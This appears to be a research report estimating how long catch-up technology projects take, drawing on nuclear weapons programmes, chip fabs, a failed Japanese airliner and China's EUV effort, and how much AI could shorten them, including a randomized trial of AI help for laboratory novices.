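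China's record with DUV supports the late view, though less strongly than it did a year ago. SMEE, the state-backed lithography company founded in 2002, has sold hardly any of its older machines. In July 2026, however, The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported that a state-backed Shanghai company had begun to make immersion machines. James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, puts Chinese output at only five machines a year, compared with ASML's 130.

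Working EUV chips by about 2030 therefore seem plausible, but large-scale production before the mid-2030s would require China to catch up faster than Mansfield's average imitator, and to do so without ASML's suppliers. If a fab began using a DUV machine with Chinese lenses for daily production, that would be a good reason to move these dates earlier. Another powerful light source would be a weaker reason, since ASML's history suggests that a country can have the light source many years before it has the machine.

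## What the successful cases share and what failed projects add

China's EUV project has already lasted longer than any of the three projects that reached their goals. Afrigen's vaccine project has lasted one month longer than the longest of the three. The table lists the time budgets in months.

| Project | End point | Total | Institutional | Cognitive | Physical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet atomic bomb | First test | 49 | 1–5 | 0–13 | 31–48 |
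| Samsung's memory chips | First working chip | 9 | 1–3 | 2–8 | 0–4 |
| Samsung's memory chips | First profit | 58 | 36–46 | 0–10 | 12–18 |
| TSMC's first Arizona fab | Volume production | 54 | 11–33 | 0–6 | 21–37 |
| Afrigen's mRNA vaccine | Unfinished (plant certified) | 59 or more | 4–32 | 7–31 | 8–36 |
| China's EUV machine | Unfinished | 88 or more | 6–18 | 10–72 | 10–72 |

Understanding the technology took at most 27 percent of the time in every finished project except Samsung's first working chip. The institutional part varied far more, from 2 percent for the Soviet bomb to 79 percent for Samsung's first profit.

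But few of those institutional months came from trouble inside the projects. Samsung spent 33 of them waiting for the price of memory to recover, and TSMC lost time to permits and a shortage of skilled workers. None of the three projects had an owner who hesitated for a year, ran out of money or found that his managers could not run a large project. Stalin had made the bomb the country's first priority, Samsung's other companies covered the project's losses, and TSMC had been building fabs for decades. Samsung did have such troubles in the 1970s, but the table counts its time only from 1983.

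Time budgets don't show these advantages because they record only the months a project lost. A project that never ran out of money lost no months looking for it. If Samsung's money had run out in 1985, nobody would have drawn up a time budget for its memory chips. We can learn from successful projects how long institutions delayed them, but not how often institutions stop a project altogether.

If this is survivorship bias, a complete list of attempts should include many that stopped, mostly because of decisions, money, management or politics rather than because nobody could understand the technology.

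### Seventeen attempts to build a nuclear weapon

Companies that give up on copying a product seldom announce it, so complete lists of attempts are rare. Nuclear weapons projects are an exception, because intelligence agencies and scholars have spent decades looking for them. In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions*, the political scientist Jacques Hymans compares 17 of these projects. He times each one from the government's decision to pursue the bomb, excluding any earlier exploration of the possibility. The project ends with the first successful test, with the first operational weapons if there was no test, or when the government gives up.

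All seven nuclear weapons projects that began before 1970 succeeded. The United States took 3 years, the Soviet Union 4, Britain and France 6 each, China 9, India 10 and Israel 15. The average was 7.6 years, which Hymans gives as about seven. Only three of the ten projects that began later succeeded, and they took about 17 years on average.

| Country | Start | Years | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
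| Libya | 1970 | 33 | Gave up in a deal with the United States and Britain |
| South Korea | 1970 | 8 | Gave up under American pressure |
| Pakistan | 1972 | 18 | Succeeded |
| South Africa | 1974 | 5 | Succeeded |
| Yugoslavia | 1974 | 13 | Gave up after many scientists had left |
| Brazil | 1978 | 12 | Gave up, perhaps because it felt less threatened |
| North Korea | 1980 | 29 | Succeeded |
| Iraq | 1982 | 9 | Stopped by the Gulf War |
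| Iran | 1985 | 26 by 2011 | Undecided |
| Syria | 2001 | 6 | Apparently stopped by an Israeli air strike |

The later projects were no quicker, even though much of the science had become public and most of the later starters had already run a research reactor for years. This suggests that understanding the technology was not the main obstacle. In 2009 Thomas Reed and Danny Stillman, two veterans of the American nuclear programme, wrote that any well-industrialized society with enough money and determination could build a bomb in less than three years. On Hymans's list, the American project took three years and every other project took longer.

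Hymans blames the slowdown mainly on bad management. In his view, a nuclear project needs large numbers of scientists and technicians who care about the work and cooperate. Managers have to win their commitment, give them resources and let them control how they work. In *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation* (2013), he argues that the quality of management depends on the kind of state. Some states have rules and habits that keep politicians out of technical decisions. In others, which he calls neopatrimonial, a "big man" rules and officials expect him to interfere. Most of the early projects were in the first kind of state and most of the later ones were in the second.

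Lack of money does not explain the failures well. Countries that built the bomb started with an average income per head of $3,773 (in 1990 international dollars), while those that failed started with $5,520.

China built its bomb in nine years despite being poor and in turmoil, but it could easily have failed with the same physics and industry. Hymans gives much of the credit to Nie Rongzhen, the general in charge, who valued expertise above political loyalty and finished three years ahead of the original target. Two years after the test, Mao launched the Cultural Revolution, during which many scientists ended up working on farms. Hymans argues that if Nie had only met the original target, China would probably still have had no bomb ten years later.

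Libya had the opposite problem. In 1997 it bought a complete kit for an enrichment plant from the network of A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani scientist who sold nuclear technology, and it also obtained a weapon design. When inspectors came to remove the equipment after Libya gave up the programme in 2003, much of it was still in its packing crates. *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2016) describes a programme whose scientists often did not come to work. Staff left some equipment unopened because they feared the unsteady electricity supply would break it. For up to six years, Libya had much of the knowledge and hardware it needed but made almost no progress.

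The Soviet bomb is harder to fit into Hymans's theory. In *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 3* (McAllister, Chase and colleagues, 2013), a set of reviews of his book, Matthew Fuhrmann points out that Stalin's state was neopatrimonial yet had the second-fastest project of all. Hymans replies that institutions create tendencies that unusual people or circumstances can overcome. Elsewhere he cites Holloway's finding that Soviet physicists kept much of their autonomy inside the police state.

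That may be true, but the reply makes the theory harder to test. A historian who already knows that a project succeeded may more easily see respect for scientists in its records. Hymans calls his numerical measure of state institutions very crude and wants better measures.

### Whether Iraq was failing or interrupted

Specialists disagree most about Iraq, and the case affects the figures for the whole list. *Botching the Bomb* (Hymans 2012) describes a programme that made a good start after Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, because the attack had roused the scientists' national pride. Then Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, took control. He set impossible deadlines and made teams compete by duplicating one another's work. In 1987 he asked the head of one team how long it needed to get its first machine running. The man thought it would take two years but was afraid to say so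 and answered one. Kamel gave him 45 days, and the machine broke on its first run.

After ten years and $1 billion, Iraq's nuclear weapons programme had produced no weapons-grade uranium. Hymans writes that by 1991 its scientists were exhausted, cynical and divided. He concludes that the programme had already collapsed from within when the Gulf War ended it.

The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer wrote a history of the Iraqi and Libyan programmes from archives and fieldwork. She also blames institutions, but for nearly the opposite reason. She argues that dictators like Saddam weaken the state to protect their own power, which leaves them with no reliable way to plan or check complicated technical work. Saddam left his scientists alone most of the time and did not know how badly they were doing. In 1985 they promised him a breakthrough by 1990 without saying what it would be. When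 they could no longer hide the delays, they blamed an agency that Kamel ran, and Saddam put Kamel in charge of the programme.

By her account, the programme then began to make progress. Kamel ignored Saddam's rule against seeking foreign help and bought equipment from Germany and other countries. He threatened to imprison anyone who deliberately caused delays, but never did. She thinks Iraq would most likely have had nuclear weapons in the mid-1990s if Saddam had not invaded Kuwait in 1990.

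Gaurav Kampani, another of the reviewers, supports part of her account. He writes that the scientists were fairly free to run the project until 1987 but achieved little. He blames the chief scientist's authoritarian style and his choice of an unproven method over a proven one, as well as Iraq's weak industry and shortage of technical staff. He also asks why the same state managed to build ballistic missiles and chemical weapons. If bad government alone had stopped the nuclear project, it should have stopped those too. Some of Iraq's delay must therefore have been cognitive or physical, caused by the difficulty of the task.

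In response to the forecast of an Iraqi bomb, Hymans argues that one cannot simply remove the war, because invading Kuwait was typical of Saddam and avoiding it would have required a different ruler. International inspectors estimated in 1997 that Iraq could have made a bomb with its own material by 1994 at the earliest, and Hymans thinks even that was too generous.

Braut-Hegghammer's description of the years before 1987 is easier to trust than her forecast, which nobody can check. If the forecast is right, Iraq would have needed about 13 years, less time than Pakistan or North Korea. Four of the ten later projects would then have succeeded, in 16 years on average.

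She and Hymans agree that the obstacle was largely institutional. They disagree about whether better managers inherited a programme that could still succeed.

Priority may have mattered as well as management. Braut-Hegghammer mainly blames both failures on neither leader putting the bomb first, according to a seminar summary by VCDNP, a research centre in Vienna. Saddam started a war just as his programme was improving, and Gaddafi spent the 1990s offering to trade his programme for better relations with the United States.

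Her 2018 Good Authority article, *Why North Korea succeeded at getting nuclear weapons*, contrasts them with Kim Jong Un, who made nuclear weapons his main goal and protected scientists from his purges. That may explain North Korea's later missiles, but it cannot explain the first bomb, because Kim came to power only in late 2011.

### Other explanations for the later failures

Export controls are the obvious alternative explanation to bad management. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, the year that divides Hymans's list. But Hymans points out that the treaty's controls and inspections were weak until the early 1990s, and four of the six abandoned projects, those of South Korea, Yugoslavia, Brazil and Iraq, had ended by 1991. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports a study by R. Scott Kemp of 21 programmes to build enrichment centrifuges. Kemp thinks it is misguided to assume that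 most countries' ability to build nuclear weapons depends on what they can import.

The controls may still have slowed the work without stopping any shipments. Saddam told his scientists to avoid foreign help because it might alert the outside world, so they chose old, inefficient methods they could master alone. Fear of discovery made years of technical trial and error necessary.

Hymans's list gives little support to the idea that the choice of technical route explains the delays because enriched uranium is supposedly harder to make than plutonium. Of the nine countries that succeeded after the United States, six used plutonium first and three used uranium, including South Africa, the fastest of the later projects. Kampani's point about Iraq is narrower, and this comparison doesn't contradict it, since a team can choose a good route but a bad method of pursuing it.

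Voluntary abandonment is a more serious problem for Hymans, because a government that stops when its protector objects gives no evidence that its managers were incompetent. South Korea gave in to American pressure and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1975, according to The Diplomat's *North Korea Goes Nuclear* (2019). The United States also persuaded Taiwan several times not to build the bomb.

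38 North's *Why North Korea Got the Bomb (And Iran Did Not, for Now)* (2026) explains the difference mainly by military force. It argues that Israel was willing to risk war to stop Iraq, Syria and Iran, while South Korea refused to risk it with North Korea. Syria fits this explanation better than Iraq, which fits badly because Hymans and Braut-Hegghammer both think the 1981 strike made Saddam more determined. For Iran, 38 North leaves open whether the campaigns of 2025 and 2026 have prevented a bomb or only delayed it.

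Of the six abandoned projects, only Libya's and Yugoslavia's clearly failed on their own. Yugoslavia had sent many young scientists to train in the West, but thousands of its scientists and engineers eventually moved there, so Tito lacked the people he needed when he ordered a bomb in 1974. Outside pressure or force stopped South Korea and apparently Syria, Brazil may have lost its reason to continue, and Iraq's case is disputed. These cases weaken the claim that bad management explains the record, but they support the wider claim that projects usually stop for institutional reasons. Few commercial projects face air strikes or threats from an ally, so the failure rate does not carry over to industry.

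The list also depends on what counts as a start. Hymans began with an earlier data set and made four changes, including removing Argentina and adding Syria. The data set had classed Yugoslavia's effort after 1974 as mere exploration, apparently because it failed. Hymans corrected this, but the error shows how survivorship bias can get into a list of attempts, since a project that fails early leaves little evidence that anyone was serious.

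The same problem may affect the perfect early record. Hymans leaves out Nazi Germany, Sweden and Switzerland because scholars generally think these countries only explored the possibility. If all three counted as failed attempts, the early success rate would fall from seven in seven to seven in ten. Adding Taiwan to the later group would make that group's rate three in eleven. With both changes, the gap between the early and later groups would be smaller but still large.

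The dates are just as open to argument. Miller and Narang (2018), in *North Korea Defied the Theoretical Odds*, trace North Korea's efforts to the early 1960s, when it asked the Soviet Union and China for help with a weapons programme. It decided to go ahead alone only at the end of the 1970s. From 1994 to 2002 it froze its plutonium work under an agreement with the United States, and its first test, in 2006, was so weak that Hymans does not count it. North Korea's delay is 29 years by his dates, 18 if we count the 2006 test and subtract the freeze, and nearly 50 if we start in the early 1960s.

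Finally, the countries that started later may have been less capable. Nicholas Miller, in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that since the late 1970s the threat of American sanctions has deterred states from starting nuclear weapons projects, although sanctions have not stopped projects already under way. If the deterred states were mostly those with strong trade and industry, the ones that went ahead would have been less able to succeed. That would explain part of the slowdown, and a capable country that started today might be much faster than the recent average.

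### How to count projects that never finished

The 17-year average for the later projects covers only three of the ten. The other seven are censored cases, which give only a minimum time. Libya, for instance, spent 33 years and would have needed more.

Leaving these seven out would be a mistake, and so would treating the dates they stopped as finishing dates. The ten durations add up to 159 years, or 15.9 per project, which is less than the average for the successes because this method counts projects abandoned early as projects finished quickly.

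The 15.9-year figure is a lower bound, because it would be the true average only if all seven unfinished projects had been about to succeed when they stopped or were last observed. If each had needed two more years, the average for all ten would be above 17. Libya was nowhere near success after 33 years, so the true average must be considerably higher.

A rough way to include the unfinished projects is to divide all the years of work by the number of successes.

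| Projects begun | Attempts | Successes | Average years of the successes | Years of work per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1970 | 7 | 7 | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| Since 1970 | 10 | 3 | 17.3 | 53 |
| All | 17 | 10 | 10.5 | 21.2 |

The two measures agree for the early projects because none failed. For the later projects, the second measure is three times the first. If every project had the same chance of success each year, 53 years would be the best estimate of how long an attempt takes when nobody gives up.

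But the chance of success surely changes as a project goes on. Statisticians often use another method, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, which does not assume a constant chance. At the time of each success, it calculates the share that succeeded among the projects still running just before then.

South Africa succeeded in year 5, when all ten were running, so nine tenths remained unsuccessful. By year 18, five others had stopped and only four were running. Pakistan's success was one in four, which leaves 0.9 × 0.75, or about 68 percent, without a bomb. By year 29 only North Korea and Libya were left in the data, and North Korea's success halves the figure to 34 percent. The estimated chance of success therefore passes one half only in year 29, while half of the successful projects had finished by year 18. (If Iran's project counts as still running in 2026, the last figure is 45 percent instead of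 34, but the halfway point stays at year 29.)

Both calculations assume that abandoned projects had the same prospects as those that continued. But Hymans argues that leaders lose interest because their programmes are going badly. If so, the abandoned projects would have taken longer than the estimates suggest. South Korea's might have taken less time, since it stopped under pressure and its industry was growing quickly.

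With only three successes, a single case can also change the result a lot. If Iraq had succeeded after 13 years, the years of work per success would be 41 instead of 53. All of these numbers imply a typical wait well above 17 years, though none is a forecast.

### SpaceJet and HSMC

Commercial projects can fail without sanctions or air strikes. In March 2008 Mitsubishi Heavy Industries launched a regional jet, later called the SpaceJet, with an order from All Nippon Airways. It promised the first delivery for 2013. This was Japan's first new airliner since the 1960s, but Mitsubishi already made wings for Boeing's 787 and could buy modern engines from Pratt & Whitney.

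The jet first flew in November 2015, more than seven years after the launch. Test aircraft flew for thousands of hours, but no regulator certified the design. Mitsubishi postponed the first delivery six times, froze most of the work in October 2020 and cancelled the project in February 2023, almost 15 years after it began. Press reports put the cost at about 1 trillion yen.

Certification was the SpaceJet's biggest problem. An aircraft maker has to prove to regulators that its design stays safe when things go wrong, and in 2017 Mitsubishi announced another two-year delay because it had to move electronic equipment and rearrange the wiring. When it cancelled the jet, it admitted that it had not understood the certification process well enough at the start. The main version of the jet was also too heavy for the limits on regional jets in American airlines' contracts with their pilots. Then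 the pandemic reduced demand for aircraft and Mitsubishi's willingness to fund the project.

Much of what Mitsubishi lacked in the seven years after the first flight was tacit knowledge, though the delay looks institutional because the jet was waiting for a regulator's approval. A company that had certified several airliners would have known where to put the wiring before it built the first jet. The SpaceJet is therefore a partial exception to the pattern in the nuclear list, since missing know-how contributed a good deal to the failure, even though money and the market determined when the project ended.

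China's ARJ21, another regional jet from an inexperienced maker, was also years late. The program began in 2002, the jet first flew in 2008, and the Chinese regulator certified it at the end of 2014, twelve years after the start. The state had kept funding the ARJ21, while the SpaceJet, at the same point in its development, was about to lose most of its funding. A study of only certified airliners would include the ARJ21's twelve years but miss the SpaceJet's fifteen.

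Wuhan Hongxin Semiconductor Manufacturing (HSMC) stopped at a much earlier stage. The company started in November 2017 and planned to invest 128 billion yuan, or nearly $20 billion, in making 14 nm and later 7 nm chips. A newly founded private company held 90 percent of the shares and a district government in Wuhan held the rest. In 2019 HSMC hired Shang-Yi Chiang, who had run research and development at TSMC, as chief executive. It also recruited other experienced engineers from Taiwan.

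HSMC could therefore buy machines as well as hire people who knew how to make advanced chips. In December 2019 it celebrated the arrival of an ASML lithography machine, an older DUV model. Within weeks it had pledged the machine to a bank as security for a loan of about 580 million yuan. Contractors complained that HSMC had not paid them, and a legal dispute held up part of the site.

In July 2020 the district government warned that the project was badly short of money and might stop. Chiang resigned that summer and later called his time there a nightmare. The district took over the company in November, and in February 2021 HSMC, which had never produced chips commercially, told its remaining staff to leave.

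HSMC lasted 39 months, less than any finished project in the table except Samsung's first working chip. TSMC's Arizona fab was still under construction at that age. Including HSMC's 39 months in an average as a completed duration would understate how long an advanced fab takes to build. The money ran out before Chiang's engineers could try, so the 39 months are no guide to how long they would have needed.

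## How far AI could shorten design and production learning

An AI that understood chips better than HSMC's engineers would not have solved the company's failure to pay its contractors. If a project keeps its funding, an AI could shorten the delay by designing faster and by finding the faults in a new plant with fewer trial batches. The time saved depends largely on the work the AI leaves unchanged.

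### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out that adding processors to a computer speeds up only the part of a program that they can share. The same arithmetic applies to a project. If a share *p* of the critical path becomes *s* times as fast and the rest stays the same, the whole project becomes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times as fast. Suppose design is a quarter of the critical path. Doubling its speed makes the project 1.14 times as fast, a tenfold increase makes it 1.29 times as fast, and no increase can take it past 1.33.

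In the hypothetical 52-month factory, an AI that made design instant and halved the number of learning cycles would save 6 months on each. The factory would reach volume production in 40 months, 23 percent sooner. If the factory also had to wait for the machine that arrives in month 38, it would take 44 months.

The results are similar for real fabs. According to C.C. Wei, TSMC takes two to three years to build a fab and one to two years to ramp it up. Halving the ramp would save between an eighth of the total time, if the build takes three years and the ramp one, and a quarter, if each takes two.

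The time budgets record what each project was waiting for, so Amdahl's law applies to them directly. The last column of the table shows how much faster each project would have gone if its cognitive part had taken no time. For the two unfinished projects, the figure covers only the time so far.

| Project | Months | Cognitive months | Speed with instant understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet atomic bomb | 49 | 0–13 | 1.0–1.4 times |
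| Samsung, first working chip | 9 | 2–8 | 1.3–9 times |
| Samsung, first profit | 58 | 0–10 | 1.0–1.2 times |
| TSMC's first Arizona fab | 54 | 0–6 | 1.0–1.1 times |
| Afrigen's vaccine | 59 so far | 7–31 | 1.1–2.1 times |
| China's EUV machine | 88 so far | 10–72 | 1.1–5.5 times |

The ninefold figure for Samsung is too high, because it counts all the time spent waiting for trial batches as learning. Even a perfect designer would have wanted to see one batch, which took about two months. Adding a month for plans and the announcement gives a total of three months instead of nine.

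The other finished projects have low figures partly because they got knowledge from outside. The Soviet Union had Klaus Fuchs, and TSMC had its own plants in Taiwan. An AI might help a follower without such sources more. By David Holloway's dates, the Soviet bomb would have taken 65 to 89 months without espionage, so an AI that fully replaced the spies would have made the project 1.3 to 1.8 times as fast as it would have been without either.

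But an AI probably could not have replaced them fully. A brilliant theorist might have calculated some of the facts about plutonium that Fuchs passed on, but would still have needed plutonium to check the results.

### Limits on the return to intelligence

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, names five such limits on how much AI could help with a given task. He imagines an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. It has no body, but it can direct people and control laboratory equipment. This report added the examples in the table and matched his limits to the parts of the delay.

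| Limit | Example | Part of the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | An advanced wafer takes 14 to 20 weeks | Physical |
| Need for data | A new plant has not yet run enough wafers to reveal its faults | Cognitive, but only physical work supplies the data |
| Intrinsic complexity | A change in one step causes a defect hundreds of steps later | Cognitive, and physical because it adds learning cycles |
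| Constraints from humans | A vaccine needs trials before a regulator can license it | Institutional |
| Physical laws | A reactor of a given power makes only so much plutonium a day | Physical |

In a production ramp, the speed of the outside world sets how long each learning cycle takes, while missing data and complexity increase the number of cycles needed. AI can therefore reduce the number of cycles more easily than it can shorten each one.

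Complexity may be less of an obstacle in a factory than in some of the cases Amodei has in mind. His example is a chaotic system, such as three bodies orbiting one another, where tiny initial differences soon make prediction hopeless. A chip process is complicated, but the same recipe gives nearly the same result each time, as it must for the chips to be sellable. Engineers can therefore learn from each batch, and a better mind could presumably learn more.

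Amodei expects the limits to hold intelligence back heavily at first and less over time, as AI finds ways around them. It might, for example, invent a laboratory test that replaces experiments on live animals. A workaround helps a catch-up project only if it arrives before the project would have finished anyway. A new test that takes six years to develop and approve would not have helped Afrigen get its certificate sooner.

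He is most optimistic about biological discovery. He thinks more talented researchers could make major discoveries, such as new measurement tools, at ten times today's rate or more. The same few people often make several of them, which suggests skill rather than luck. Some also came much later than they could have. Biologists knew of the bacterial system behind CRISPR for about 25 years before anyone realized it could be used for gene editing. Many of these discoveries also don't depend on one another, so many AI researchers could pursue them at once.

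That argument applies poorly to a follower's production ramp-up. The follower has to fix nearly all the faults in one process before the product sells, and some faults stay hidden until it has fixed others. This differs from a search for hundreds of separate discoveries, any of which would be welcome.

A more general objection is that lists like this rest on the assumption that an AI would be only somewhat better than the best people. If an AI put more thought into one factory than humanity has ever put into any subject, it might find ways around limits that look firm today. This possibility is hard to rule out, but it is also hard to estimate how many months it would save.

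### A chip engineer's estimate

John Coleman develops AI models for a Samsung chip fab in the United States. In *John Coleman's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, he estimates that if an AI could do all digital office work at ten times human speed, chip output would grow only 20 to 30 percent faster than it does now.

The 20 to 30 percent applies to the growth rate, not to the number of chips. Capacity for advanced chips is expected to grow by about 14 percent a year, and he thinks the AI would raise this to between 16.8 and 18.2 percent. After three years, the world would have only 8 to 11 percent more capacity than without the AI.

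He expects AI to greatly speed up defect analysis, plant planning and technician training. But manufacturers would still have to wait for buildings and machines, and for wafers to come out of the fab. He says that getting a leading-edge process to an acceptable yield has historically taken one to two years of running wafers, studying the failures and changing the settings.

He doubts that simulation could replace those wafers. A change in step 50 might cause a defect in step 350, and one defect can have several causes. The sensors may not have recorded the signal that would reveal the cause. Some faults appear only when the plant runs a thousand wafers a day, so nobody would know to simulate them.

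By Amdahl's law, the estimate that a tenfold increase in the speed of office work would raise growth by 20 to 30 percent implies that this work is 19 to 26 percent of the critical path, assuming growth speeds up in proportion as projects get shorter. Even an infinitely fast AI would then raise growth by only 23 to 34 percent. The conclusion therefore depends much more on office work's share of the critical path than on the AI's speed. He has seen this from inside a fab, but he gives no breakdown that would let anyone check the share.

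He calls the 20 to 30 percent a guess based on his own experience. He is 70 to 80 percent confident about which tasks hold the industry back, and less sure what an AI could do about them. He also gives ASML's output of EUV machines inconsistently, as about 65 a quarter in one place and about 65 a year in another. ASML's *Annual Report 2025* lists 48 EUV machines counted in its sales for 2025, up from 44 the year before. Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026) gives 17 for the third quarter of 2026, so 65 must be a yearly figure.

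He would change his mind if, among other things, ASML went from making about 65 machines a year to more than 200 within two years. ASML (2026) puts its capacity for standard EUV machines at around 65 in 2026. It plans to add 30 percent for 2027 and is looking into another 30 percent for 2028, which would bring capacity to about 110 a year. That is far below his threshold, but it is a large increase that does not depend on the kind of AI he imagines.

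An ordinary boom in orders may even match the whole effect he expects from AI. Suppose capacity for advanced chips rises in line with the number of EUV machines, and both have been growing by 14 percent a year. If the number of machines added each year then rises by 30 percent two years in a row, capacity grows by about 16 percent in the first year and 18 percent in the second, which is the top of his range. AI could add to this growth, but the comparison suggests that his range is narrow for something so uncertain. It also fits his view that the supply of machines matters a great deal.

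A more basic problem is that the growth of an established industry is a poor guide to how long a newcomer needs. *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, similarly argues that even a good forecast of economic growth would not tell us when a particular technology would arrive. Epoch AI complains that almost nobody estimates how long a capable AI would need to develop one specific thing. It proposes choosing a technology and defining it precisely, stating what the AI can do, and then estimating the time or resources required.

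Samsung's 64K memory chip allows a rough estimate. Suppose an AI could design a chip as good as Micron's, but Samsung still had to make it on its existing production lines. Samsung's licence probably saved about a year of development, so without it Samsung would have needed about 21 months to make a working chip. With the AI instead, it would have needed 9 months or less. The AI would hardly have brought forward Samsung's first profit, because prices did not recover until 1987.

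### Ways to learn from fewer batches

A production ramp almost certainly needs physical batches, but it is much less clear how many, and an AI might reduce the number in several ways.

AI could choose better experiments. Suppose a chip fails for one of 63 possible causes, and engineers can apply the correction for any of them to any wafer. If they test half of the remaining causes with each batch, they need six batches, or twelve months at two months each. A better plan needs only one batch of six wafers. The engineers number the causes from 1 to 63 and write each number with six binary digits. The first wafer gets the corrections for every cause whose first digit is 1, the second wafer gets those for every cause whose second digit is 1, and so on. Reading each good wafer as a 1 and each bad wafer as a 0 then gives the number of the true cause. If all six wafers are bad, the cause is not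 on the list.

This is a best case, because real corrections interfere with one another and the random variation in yield that Roger Bohn measured would blur the pattern. The list may also omit faults that nobody knows to look for, as the engineer pointed out. Statisticians have known such designs for decades and good engineers already use some of them, so an AI would save only the batches that people still waste.

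Several pilot lines could run different experiments at the same time. Suppose a process needs 24 experiments, each lasting two months, and the longest sequence in which each experiment depends on the previous one contains four. One line running one experiment at a time needs 48 months. Three lines need at least 16 months and six need at least 8. Twelve lines also need at least 8, because those four experiments must still run one after another. An AI could plan and interpret all these experiments at once, which might be too much for a small team. But somebody would have to pay for the extra lines and find machines for them, and a result from one line may not hold on another.

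Even an imperfect simulation can save batches. Suppose one in three changes to the process works, so that engineers need three batches on average to find an improvement. A simulation that rejects half of the bad changes, and none of the good ones, raises the success rate to one in two. Engineers then need two batches on average, and a twelve-month ramp shrinks to eight months.

How well this would work depends on what the simulation is based on. An AI trained on TSMC's R&D tests would probably have approved the spun-on insulator that later failed in volume production, just as the engineers did. A model of how the film shrinks as it bakes might have revealed the problem, but only if someone had known that shrinkage mattered.

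An AI could also design a product that is easier to make, for example by splitting one large chip into eight small ones. By the simple yield formula, a chip of 800 square millimetres reaches a yield of 80 percent at 0.028 defects per square centimetre, while a chip of 100 square millimetres reaches it at eight times that defect rate. Going from the higher rate to the lower one takes three halvings, so if each halving takes four months, the small chips are ready to sell a year earlier. The saving would be smaller in practice, because joining the chips together adds steps that can also go wrong.

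The experience of two Korean chip makers shows that starting with a simpler product can save time. Hyundai's yields on SRAM were still unsatisfactory more than a year after Samsung's first fab was running well with the simpler DRAM. Hyundai also had less experience, so the choice of product doesn't explain the whole gap. Samsung's choice took good judgement rather than a scientific breakthrough, and a capable AI could probably advise anyone who asked on which product to start with.

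Even if these methods together cut the hypothetical factory's production ramp-up to a single two-month batch that confirms the design works, the project would still take 42 months instead of 52. If design were also instant, the total would fall to 36 months, 34 of them for construction and approval.

### A trial with 153 novices

The best experimental evidence on AI and hands-on work comes from a biology laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, participants worked alone on tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no teacher or written instructions. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading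 language models of the time from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters.

The AI made no clear difference to the main result. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent).

With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The 95 percent confidence interval for the AI group's success rate runs from about a quarter of the other group's rate to 2.6 times that rate. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. At the rates that occurred, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

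Some of the other results favour AI. In the AI group, 68.8 percent succeeded in keeping human cells alive and growing, compared with 55.3 percent of the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner on average. This average counts people who never succeeded as taking until the end of the trial, so some of the six days comes from the higher success rate and not from faster work. Across all tasks, the pooled estimate is that AI makes success 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues calculated this estimate after seeing that the main result was uninformative, so it deserves less weight than a planned analysis.

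The AI group also got further in the tasks they did not finish, and did better at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Early steps may therefore be a misleading measure of a catch-up project's progress, because AI could bring many more projects to a first laboratory sample without bringing many more to a finished product.

In one task, participants had to choose the right DNA fragments and reagents, and the AI models often gave them wrong sequences or products, which was a cognitive failure by the AI rather than a physical one by the participants. The models have improved since mid-2025, so this obstacle may be smaller now. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because a video can show how to handle cells and what healthy ones look like.

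The trial also suggests that some tacit knowledge is easier to pick up than people think. The researchers had expected growing cells to be difficult without a mentor, yet more than half of the participants who had only the internet succeeded. Videos may teach some of what experts pass on in person. This may not be true of skills that nobody films, such as tuning a machine that only a few companies own.

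The trial is weak evidence of how much an AI would help a company like Afrigen. Afrigen's scientists were trained, and could have spotted many of the models' mistakes. Hong and colleagues note that in other studies AI systems have helped trained researchers work faster, and they think the difference in expertise may explain why the novices gained so little. On the other hand, the trial left out much of the work that AI advice would be least likely to shorten, such as ordering equipment and waiting for materials, which caused Afrigen a good deal of trouble.

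### AI in yield work and automated laboratories

Chip makers already use AI to look for the causes of low yield. A model can sort pictures of defects, compare failed wafers with the records of the machines they passed through, and suggest which machine to check. It can also use data from wafers made for sale, which adds data without taking capacity away from production. AI helps most when the cause is already in the records, because otherwise engineers need a new measurement or another batch.

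Published claims about the benefits tend to be vague. ASML says it uses AI to bring new products to market sooner, find the best order for the phases of production and diagnose faults in machines at customers' plants. It gives no figure for the time saved, and it measures efficiency as output per person. A company could double its output per person without finishing any product sooner if half as many people did the same work in the same time. ASML has a financial interest in AI, since it bought a stake in the AI company Mistral for about €1.3 billion in 2025.

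Automated laboratories, often called self-driving laboratories, could shorten the learning cycle itself. Robots carry out each experiment, and software uses the result to choose the next one. This removes the hours that samples spend waiting for someone to come to work, much as Shang-Yi Chiang's night shifts did at TSMC.

The gain from automation depends on how much of each experimental cycle is human work. Suppose an experiment on living cells takes ten days: seven for the cells to grow and three for people to prepare the samples and study the results. If automation does the human part ten times as fast, the cycle takes 7.3 days and is about 1.4 times as fast. If the cells need only one day and people need nine, the cycle takes 1.9 days and is more than five times as fast. An automated laboratory could therefore speed up the search for a good mixture of lipids much more than it could speed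 up an animal test that takes months.

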